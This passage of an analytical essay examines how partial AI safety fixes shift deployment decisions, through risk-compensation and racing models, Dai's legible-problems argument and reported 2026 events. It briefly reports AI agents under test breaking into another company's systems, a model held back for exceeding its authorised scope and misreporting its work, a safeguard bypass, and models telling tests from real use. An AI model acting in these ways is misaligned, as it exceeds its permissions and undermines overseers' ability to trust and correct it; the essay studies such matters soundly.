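# How partial safety fixes affect willingness to deploy AI in high-stakes settings

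## What a partial fix changes in a deployment decision

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew its language model Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it, because the US government had put export controls on it. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter, the government lifted the controls, and the model became available again on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but the company expects people to find other techniques.

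When an AI system that has failed is improved but not fully fixed, hospitals, regulators, companies and the public must decide whether to accept it. The decision matters most in high-stakes settings such as medicine, driving, law or banking, where one mistake can kill someone or ruin a livelihood. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, notes that malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A partial fix worsens this dilemma because the old record of failures no longer quite describes the system and there is no new record yet.

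A *visible failure* is one that the people deciding about deployment can notice and recognise as a failure. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not know until a week later. During that week, the break-in could not make OpenAI more careful. A visible failure by one model can also make a company more careful about another. Once OpenAI knew of the break-in, it postponed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by some weeks, although it said Astra had taken no part.

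A *partial fix* makes a known failure rarer or milder without eliminating it, as Anthropic's filter did. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, including the risk from failures nobody has found. *Exposure* is how often, how widely and with how much authority people use a system. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output, whether or not one claims to trust it. A doctor who says in a survey that she distrusts a dosing tool, but then prescribes the dose it suggests, relies on it. *Willingness to deploy* is how ready an institution is to put a system to use, and on what terms.

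### Between full deployment and none

The terms of deployment matter because deployment is seldom a single yes-or-no decision. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats it as a single moment for simplicity, but he notes that it is often a series of small decisions, each of which gives a system somewhat more influence. A hospital can pilot a tool on one ward, open it only to trained staff, or have a doctor check every output before anyone acts on it, though this last step protects patients only to the extent that the doctor actually checks.

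Developers have a similar range of options. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction that a company can impose on a released model if it still controls access. The company can limit who uses the model, by blocking known abusers or admitting only an approved list. It can cap requests per hour. It can remove features, for instance by filtering outputs or by letting the model answer questions but not carry out tasks. It can forbid some uses, such as high-stakes ones. Or it can shut the model down. The first four keep the model in service but reduce its exposure.

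Companies use these middle settings. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its most advanced cybersecurity functions would go to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. This is *staged deployment*, in which a developer releases a system to few users or in easy conditions, then more widely as evidence comes in.

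Exposure can also rise sharply while the model stays the same. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company with a long safe record raises its hourly limit on customer requests. The old limit had forced automated agents to stop a few minutes into every hour. The higher limit makes the agents practical, businesses build on them, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers in safety-critical work.

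An institution that widens its use of a system after a fix may not be able to narrow it easily if the fix works less well than expected. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it generated false information, but neither had been out long enough for anyone to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will become less willing to withdraw models once many other products run on them, and they point out that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

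### Uses times failure rate

The basic arithmetic is one multiplication:

*expected failures = number of uses × failure rate*

A partial fix can make each use of a system safer and still lead to more failures if it persuades people to use the system more. If a hypothetical system fails once in 100 uses and people use it 1,000 times a year, they should expect 10 failures a year. If a partial fix cuts the failure rate to 1 in 500, they should expect 2 at the same level of use. But if the fix also persuades them to use the system 10,000 times a year, they should expect 20.

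Write N₀ and r₀ for the number of uses and the failure rate before the fix, and N₁ and r₁ for the same quantities after it. Failures increase when N₁ × r₁ is greater than N₀ × r₀, which is the same as saying

*N₁ / N₀ > r₀ / r₁*

If use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate fell, total failures rise despite the fix. In the example, the rate fell by a factor of 5, so the break-even point is 5,000 uses. A patient deciding about one scan cares about the rate, but a health ministry, or an insurer who pays for all the scans, also has to care about the total.

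The rule can be applied to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software. On an internal OpenAI test made of prompts that tend to induce errors, the error rate at a low setting of reasoning effort fell from 53.6% for the previous Terra to 16.7%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The rate fell by a factor of about 3.2, while the price halved. Customers who kept spending the same amount would get roughly twice the use and still see almost 40% fewer errors, but customers who quadrupled their use would see more errors than before. At the maximum setting, the rate fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, a factor of about 5.2, so the product has at least two break-even points. Both are rough, because the test used prompts that induce errors, and the factors apply to ordinary work only if everyday errors fell in the same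 proportion. One of OpenAI's own examples of a job for Terra is reading incoming invoices and entering them into accounting software, and that kind of work could plausibly grow more than threefold at half the price.

A lower failure rate also makes the remaining failures harder to detect. Suppose a hospital tries the invented system on 100 independent cases. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1 in 500, the rate after the fix, it is about 82%. Most hospitals that ran this pilot after the fix would therefore see no failures, even though the system would fail an average of 20 times in 10,000 uses. A clean pilot of this size is weak evidence of safety, though it may seem strong to the people who ran it.

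### What the sum leaves out

Counting failures treats them all as equal. Suppose nine out of ten failures cost $100 each and the tenth costs $10,000. A fix that removes eight of the $100 failures reduces the failure rate by 80% but the damage by only about 7%. Since developers tend to find common failures first, a fix may well leave the rare and expensive ones in place.

Severity is also hard to agree on. Anthropic has proposed scoring a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, on four criteria: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily others can find it. The company judged the Amazon technique minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it was assessing its own product. If it is right, the failure that took Fable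 5 off the market was highly visible but not very dangerous, and there is no reason to expect more visible failures to be more dangerous in other cases.

Then there are the errors of whoever did the work before. If the new uses replace human work, the proper comparison is between the system's failures and the mistakes that people would have made on the same cases. The outcome turns on how good those people were:

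| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The system's failures | 10 | 20 |
| Mistakes by people on the same cases, at 1 in 200 | 5 | 50 |
| Mistakes by people on the same cases, at 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If people err once in 200 cases, using the system led to 5 more mistakes than relying on people before the fix and 30 fewer after it, even though the system's own failures doubled. But if people err only once in 1,000 cases, the system led to 9 more mistakes before the fix and 10 more after it, a slightly worse result despite a fivefold improvement. The simple break-even rule is exact only when the extra uses replace nothing risky.

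Deploying a system also has benefits, such as faster diagnoses or cheaper legal help, which grow with use as failures do. Withholding it can therefore do harm that a count of its failures would miss. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time many people use them, but wonders whether they will be too safe, because less safe cars could have replaced even worse human drivers earlier. A fix may also reduce the benefits of a system. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

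Finally, the failure rate may change as use grows. A tool that reads clear scans from one hospital well may do worse on poor scans from fifty. Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem specific to recent AI: models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities. The break-even rule requires the failure rate under the new conditions, which is usually unknown.

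### Why developers hold back on their own account

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a visibly unsafe system off the market. Carlsmith's main concern is AI that seeks power against its designers' intentions, but he begins with aircraft. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he argues, people would stop flying rather than constantly die in crashes. Similarly, if house-cleaning robots were liable to kill the cat, the robot business would probably struggle and few cats would die. Failures after release are also expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The threat of lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage also discourages release, as do decision-makers' fear for themselves and their families and their concern for other people.

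Carlsmith weighs these downsides against the incentives to deploy: profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases or solving other social problems, and the pressure to keep up with or get ahead of a competitor. How much the downsides matter to a developer depends on how likely it thinks they are. A partial fix reduces the expected downsides of release and leaves the incentives unchanged or strengthens them, since a more reliable product is worth more.

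OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 show both pressures. In late September it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, amid heated competition with Anthropic and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

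Commercial incentives discourage unsafe deployment only where failures are visible and the developer bears the consequences. Carlsmith compares other cases to carbon emissions, which can profit the emitter while harming everyone else. Economists' models contain a *dangerous valley*, a range of safety levels at which deployment is profitable for the developer but harms society on balance. But Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete hard and gain from being first, yet the industry has not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market raised minimum standards. He considers it an empirical question whether AI resembles drugs or carbon in this respect.

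### Two claims, and what could test them

The worry about partial fixes combines two claims, that visible failures limit deployment and that partial fixes increase it. The first can be true without the second, because people who have watched a system fail may keep avoiding it long after it has improved. Use may also rise after a repair for unrelated reasons. Even if a fix does increase deployment, it doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. If a system only regains its old users, and they use it for the same kind of work, its lower failure rate means fewer failures than before.

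No single kind of evidence is enough to show how a partial fix changes a deployment decision. A formal model can show under what conditions a safer system leads to more harm, but not whether those conditions hold. An experiment can isolate a cause by showing a failure to a randomly chosen group of participants and not to the rest, but the participants seldom make deployment decisions in places like hospitals, and their choices in the experiment have few consequences. Surveys record what people demand of AI, which may differ from what they accept when offered a useful product. The written rules of regulators and companies show how much residual risk these institutions officially tolerate.

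Only records of real systems combine real stakes with real users, but they are also the easiest evidence to misread, because several things usually change at once. For example, Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge by use, but from 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after the model came back, it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it looks like a case of a partial fix making a company more willing to deploy.

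## Models of how developers respond when a system becomes safer

A developer whose system has become safer may release it more widely or build a more powerful version, so exposure depends partly on the failure rate. *Risk compensation* means using a safer system in riskier ways, which offsets some or all of the safety gained. Economists have built several models of this response, and in some of them a safety improvement leaves people worse off even though every developer acts rationally and knows the risks.

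### One developer and no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell built a model with a single developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer observes S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system then either causes a catastrophe or does not. Trammell's example is a catastrophe that ends humanity, but the same algebra applies to anyone who deploys something that might go badly wrong.

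The chance of avoiding catastrophe is

*P = e^(−C/S)*

This equals 1 when C is 0 and falls as C grows, but it falls more slowly when people have done more safety work. It depends only on the ratio of C to S, so doubling both capability and safety work leaves the risk unchanged.

The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there is not. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so one more unit of C always adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is the value the developer puts on life without the system, compared with catastrophe. It is positive for a developer that would rather have no system than a disaster, which is presumably the usual case. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

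*e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

Setting the derivative with respect to C equal to zero gives

*e^(−C/S) − (1/S) × e^(−C/S) × (C + k) = 0*

Dividing through by e^(−C/S) leaves 1 = (C + k)/S, so the best choice is

*C = S − k*

If S is smaller than k, the developer does not deploy at all and there is no risk. If S is larger than k, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

*P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−(1 − k/S))*

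For k = 0, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1), or about 0.37, whatever S is, because the developer uses the whole safety gain to increase capability. For k = 1, more safety work lowers the chance. At S = 2 the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance is 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 0.47, although the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. If it had stayed at C = 1, the chance would have risen to 0.78. Safety work raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe only if k is negative, which means that the developer considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe.

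Each small increase in capability raises the developer's payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until these rates are equal. Doubling S halves the risk of each step, so the developer continues until C + k has also doubled. With k = 0, C itself doubles and the risk returns to its original level. With k = 1, if C + k rises from 2 to 4, C triples from 1 to 3 while S only doubles, so the risk increases.

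Trammell compares safety work to better carrot-farming technology. If a government pays to make carrots cheaper, people will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy fewer potatoes if the two are close substitutes. In the model, safety work reduces the risk that comes with each increase in capability. A developer with a positive k treats capability and survival as partial substitutes, so it chooses more capability and accepts a lower chance of survival. The same logic extends Carlsmith's point that there are more plane crashes today than there would be if planes had stayed too dangerous for most people to fly in.

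### How much depends on the assumptions

Trammell chose the exponential function for convenience, and other functions give different answers. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer's best choice is C = √(S/3) and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is two thirds for every S, so compensation is again complete. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 still lowers the chance, but only from 0.85 to 0.81. With a third function, S/(C + S), the developer's expected payoff keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so there is no best choice of C unless something else limits it.

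In practice something usually does. An airline that flew as recklessly as it liked would save its passengers a little time and money, and after that there would be nothing more to gain. Trammell handles this by putting a ceiling on C. With his original function, k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the results are as follows:

| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | C with a ceiling of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
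|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

With a ceiling, the chance of survival follows a U shape. Early safety work makes survival less likely because it persuades the developer to deploy and then to expand. Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it can't expand further, so all additional safety gains reduce risk. But S has to rise from 4 to 6 just to restore the chance of survival at S = 2. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical when k is positive. It also fits the history of aviation, where safety work first made mass air travel possible and then made each flight far less likely to crash.

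The effect of a fix also depends on timing. If the developer has already settled on C and outsiders then add safety work, the risk falls. Real developers adjust after a delay, and until they do, people get the full benefit of the fix. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no change in behavior in the months after a fix may be looking too early.

The developer may also misjudge the fix. Suppose it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they really have, so it chooses C = 2S − k. For k = 1 and S = 2, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.22 rather than 0.61, and doubling S lowers it to 0.17. Here overconfidence makes the risk much higher at every level of safety work, but more safety work still raises the risk.

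### If safety is not what holds the developer back

The main objection to applying these models to AI is that developers may not be holding back in the first place. One critic of Trammell's argument doubted that safety worries were making people build or deploy much less. A developer already at the ceiling in the table cannot offset a safety fix by building or deploying more, so the fix simply lowers the risk.

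Trammell largely accepts this. He does not claim to know how large compensation is in AI, and he agrees that there was little restraint when he was writing, but he expects restraint to grow. If developers become able to build systems that offer enormous benefits but carry large risks, they will hold back more of what they could do, and a partial fix will release more of that unused capability. His analogy is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous that few people use it. He thinks that if heroin were made as safe as alcohol, more people would probably use it than now drink, and it would cause more deaths than alcohol does.

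Developers have shown more restraint in 2026, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Calling for a slowdown is easier than slowing down, but the claim that safety worries have no influence on what developers release is harder to defend now than it was a few years ago.

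The objection also depends on what counts as safety work. Tests that reveal a danger do not by themselves make a system safer, but they can make a developer more cautious, especially an unusually optimistic one that would otherwise go ahead. Among work that does make systems safer, Trammell prefers the kind that protects people from moderately capable systems, which developers were going to deploy anyway, without also making the most powerful systems much safer to deploy. This reduces a risk people already face, whereas making the most powerful systems safer may lead a developer to release a new one.

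### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer bears all the harm from a catastrophe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) considers a developer that bears only part of the harm it might do to others. Even a selfish developer will hold back a very unsafe system, and society is mostly fine if it deploys a very safe one. Between these is a dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for the developer to deploy but not safe enough for society. A fix does harm if it moves a system into this range but not beyond it.

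The argument is that the developer and society have different risk thresholds for deployment. In an invented example, a system might cause a harm of 10,000, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Deployment gains the developer 100 and society, including the developer, 300. If the probability of harm is p, the developer's expected gain is 100 − 1,000p, so it deploys whenever p is below 10%. Society's expected gain is 300 − 10,000p, so it is better off with deployment only when p is below 3%. In the valley between 3% and 10%, the developer deploys even though society would be better off if it didn't.

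| Risk of the harm | Developer's expected gain if it deploys | Does it deploy? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | No | 0 |
| 8% | 20 | Yes | −500 |
| 5% | 50 | Yes | −200 |
| 1% | 90 | Yes | 200 |

A fix that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% therefore leaves society 200 worse off, because the developer now deploys a system it would otherwise have withheld. A further fix that cuts the risk to 1% turns that loss into a gain of 200.

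The effect of a partial fix depends on whether the developer would have deployed the system without it. If the developer had already deployed the system at a risk of 8%, cutting the risk to 5% would save society 300. In this example, a partial fix does harm only if it lowers the risk from above the developer's 10% threshold to below it. The worst fix lowers the risk to just under 10%, where society loses almost 700.

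The valley also depends on how benefits and harms are shared. In the example, the developer gets a third of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. If it bore half the harm, it would deploy only at risks below 2%, which is stricter than society would want. Between 2% and 3%, it would withhold a system that would do more good than harm. A small additional fix there would be worth more than the reduction in risk alone, because it could lead the developer to deploy.

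Guest and colleagues note that regulators and members of the public who can influence a deployment may also push a system into the valley. They add that the same problem can arise earlier, when a developer decides whether to continue training a dangerous model. A developer that misjudges the risk may enter the valley without knowing it. They treat this false sense of security as a separate problem, because the valley exists even when the developer's estimate of the risk is exactly right.

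Some of the remedies that Guest and colleagues propose bring the two thresholds closer together. Under a licensing regime, a regulator could block deployments that are riskier than society is willing to accept. In the example, this would lower the effective threshold from 10% to 3%, if the regulator could measure the risk. Under a *windfall clause*, developers would redistribute profits above some very high level. If the clause took 70 of the developer's 100, the developer would choose to deploy only when the risk was below 3%. Other remedies limit how many developers can put society in the valley. Governments could restrict access to the largest computing clusters, and companies could better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that reckless groups cannot steal and deploy them. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing clusters might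 concentrate power.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular fields. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire. This may be a concern for a hospital regulator that supervises only the firms adapting a language model for clinical use. An appropriate standard for both the company and the specialists can leave both better off than no regulation, because it commits each of them to safety.

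Guest and colleagues still call alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, extremely valuable. They are confident that governments and foundations can reduce the problems enough to make their support for this work highly beneficial. The example partly supports this view, since a better fix leads out of the far side of the valley.

### Competition

Developers with rivals have another reason to trade a safety gain for more capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several firms race to develop a powerful AI system. Each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety, but this encourages the others to do the same.

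*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring how a safety breakthrough affects a race between AI companies. Its safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model starts from a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and will earn more if there is no disaster. A breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But companies can move along the new curve to more capable and riskier systems, and a company that doesn't may lose to a competitor that does.

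According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, compensation usually erodes only part of a safety gain, but competition can eliminate all of it. The outcome depends on how close companies are to a *performance boundary*, the point at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate there, so any fix reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety are further from the boundary, so they have room to compensate. For them, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only the largest are sure to help. Oddly, this implies that safety research is most reliably useful to the most reckless companies, as long as they adopt it.

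In the SPT model, a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Trammell, by contrast, thinks more than complete compensation should be typical for developers that have a positive k and are far below their ceiling. But Trammell also expects only partial compensation in most real cases, where developers are near a ceiling or slow to respond, so the two positions are closer than they look.

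A more recent model shows why it matters whether a fix works at every level of capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. While either continues, both face a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. The hazard grows as the technology advances and disappears once both have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits from further progress exceeds the hazard. If the firms can see each other stop, they never go beyond a ceiling, the point where these two rates are equal for firms that are level with each other. Lowering the hazard raises the ceiling.

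In one of their examples, the hazard begins at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. Progress raises a firm's prize at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly a lead increases its share of the market. The ceiling is

*(1/κ) × log((β + γ/2)/λ₀)*

The total hazard from the start to this point is (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ, which rises as λ₀ falls. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the chance of disaster is about 78% if the firms go all the way to the ceiling. If a fix halved the hazard at every level of capability and the firms stopped where they had planned to, the chance would fall to 53%. If they go on to the new ceiling, it rises to 83%. Rivalry makes the race much more dangerous in this example, but the fix raises the risk even without it. With γ = 0, when a lead brings no extra market share, halving the hazard raises the chance of disaster from 22% to 39%.

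The result changes if the fix works only on weaker systems. The firms decide where to stop based on the hazard near the ceiling, so a fix that makes only the early stages safer doesn't change where they stop, and total risk falls. Trammell's preference for making moderately capable systems safer therefore also holds with two firms.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later paper, gives a reason to be more hopeful about some kinds of safety progress. Here the two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. There is a safe level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above it. Write g for the speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, λ for a constant hazard above the safe level, α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits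 and β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. They find two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep pace with the safe level.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the other firm is not.

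If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and restraint is possible at a hazard of 0.8. A fix that halves the hazard to 0.4 makes it impossible, because running ahead of the safe level is no longer dangerous enough to deter either firm. If instead the hazard stays at 0.8 and faster safety research raises g to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. Restraint then becomes easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Making accidents rarer at a given distance above the safe level thus has the opposite effect on the race from raising the safe level faster. A single research project may well do both, and it would be hard to tell in advance which effect would be larger. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built internally, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival finds out.

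Other features of a race change how much risk developers take. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A fix might therefore tempt the company in second place to take risks more than it tempts the leader. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional computing power.

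Some of these models use precise formulas whose inputs are unknown. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. The models also assume that developers weigh safety against usefulness consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this assumption is reasonable for a company that shares one's concerns but is in a hurry, and much less reasonable for one under pressure from employees, regulators or the public. Such a company will adopt whatever satisfies those groups, which may have little to do with the actual risk, so its willingness to deploy will depend on which problems those groups can see.

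### Risk compensation outside AI

People have argued about risk compensation for half a century, mostly in connection with cars. Studies of it show how large the effect can be when lives are at stake, although they concern the users of a safer product and the models above concern its developers.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that US law had recently required in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them, but Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. Critics such as the injury researcher Leon Robertson argued that flaws in the statistical model had produced the result, and many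 later studies found little or no offsetting behavior.

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because US states introduced them at different times. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used these differences to estimate the effects of the increase in belt use that the laws caused. Total road deaths fell, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. However, the fall in deaths was considerably smaller than the US road-safety agency's estimates implied. Compensation might explain part of the gap, but so might other factors, such as differences between the people who started wearing belts and those who already did.

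Drivers do sometimes compensate for safer cars by driving less carefully. An old thought experiment imagines a car with no seat belts and a metal spike on the steering wheel pointing at the driver's chest. Anyone would drive such a car more carefully. Compensation may also take years to appear, since drivers have to notice that their cars are safer and speed limits have to change.

The strongest evidence that safer cars make drivers much more reckless comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied in 2007 and Adam Pope and Robert Tollison in 2010. Trammell thinks racing drivers respond more than ordinary drivers because they have more to gain. An ordinary driver who takes more risks gets home a few minutes earlier, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Companies racing to release the best AI model are probably more like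 the racing drivers. But even in NASCAR, Sobel and Nesbit found that the extra recklessness offset only part of the benefit of safer cars.

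## The argument that fixing visible problems removes a brake

A racing driver knows roughly how dangerous the car is, and the developers in most of the models above know how much risk they are accepting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, worries about leaders who do not know. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument, which he published in November 2025, runs as follows:

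1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They are likely to go ahead despite problems they cannot see.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its future, and may make one more likely. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He ranks this above solving problems of either kind, since a solution to an illegible problem may never reach a deployed system.

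Dai has very powerful future systems in mind, but the same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a hospital refuses to buy a transcription tool because it invents drug names. The vendor fixes this, and the hospital buys the tool. If the tool also leaves out allergies when patients have strong accents, and nobody has checked for that, the fix exposes patients to an error they would otherwise have avoided.

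The argument depends on the order of events. In a hypothetical example, a powerful system is ready in 2030, but leaders wait to deploy it until researchers solve a visible problem in 2036. Other researchers solve a hidden problem in 2034, so leaders deploy the system with both problems solved. If extra work solves the visible problem in 2032 instead, they deploy it with the hidden problem still open. If the hidden problem were solved in 2031, the extra work would do no harm. If it were solved in 2040, leaders would deploy too early in either case, but the extra work would make them do so four years sooner. If leaders were never going to wait, they would deploy in 2030 with both problems open, and any progress on the visible one would be a gain.

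### Whether leaders wait

Several people who replied to Dai thought leaders would not wait. One called his first premise the *halt assumption* and doubted it, because leaders have not halted AI development despite its well-known unsolved problems. This commenter said the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. A third pointed out that online software companies release products early because they can fix bugs later with an update.

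Dai replied that his argument still works if one replaces "legible problems" with problems that are likely to hold up deployment. He thinks that for most AI companies these include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or expresses a wish to cause human extinction.

This reply preserves the argument's logic but makes it apply much less widely, because leaders release models despite many problems they understand. Dai thought of the argument after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter answered that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Companies do wait because of some problems, as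 OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show, so anyone who uses Dai's argument has to check its first premise for each problem.

If work on a visible problem fails, that failure can be a reason for caution. Another commenter noted that if defences against attacks on AI safeguards keep failing, the published results could support stricter policy.

### Problems that leaders cannot see

Dai at first declined to give examples of illegible problems because he expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal. He then listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that power gained through AI may corrupt people. Another is that AI may manipulate people without anyone intending it to. A third is that competition for status may have shaped human morality in frightening ways, which would matter a great deal if powerful AI acted on people's moral views.

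One commenter on Dai's original post suspected that researchers neglect many such problems for good reason, and raised the possibility that Dai's argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. The commenter thought most of the philosophical problems could wait until people have built very capable AI, as long as it is *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it. But someone would still have to decide who gets to correct it, and the commenter conceded that public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones.

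Some researchers expect hidden problems to become obvious on their own as AI becomes more capable, as one danger already has through reports of chatbot users developing psychosis. If they are right, it makes sense to work on problems before leaders notice them, so that solutions are ready when leaders want them. Dai, however, admits to feeling somewhat hopeless about making all the problems on his list legible. He suggests a shortcut that came out of a discussion with a commenter, which is for leaders to assume that important problems exist that neither they nor their advisers can see, and not to base a major decision only on the problems they know about. This is hard to turn into a rule for deployment, because a leader can never show that no unknown problems remain.

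Campaigning on a single visible problem has a related weakness. Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, for concentrating on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. He argues that if someone found a convincing solution, the public would see no further reason to hold back, even though many other problems would remain.

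### The case for fixing what one can

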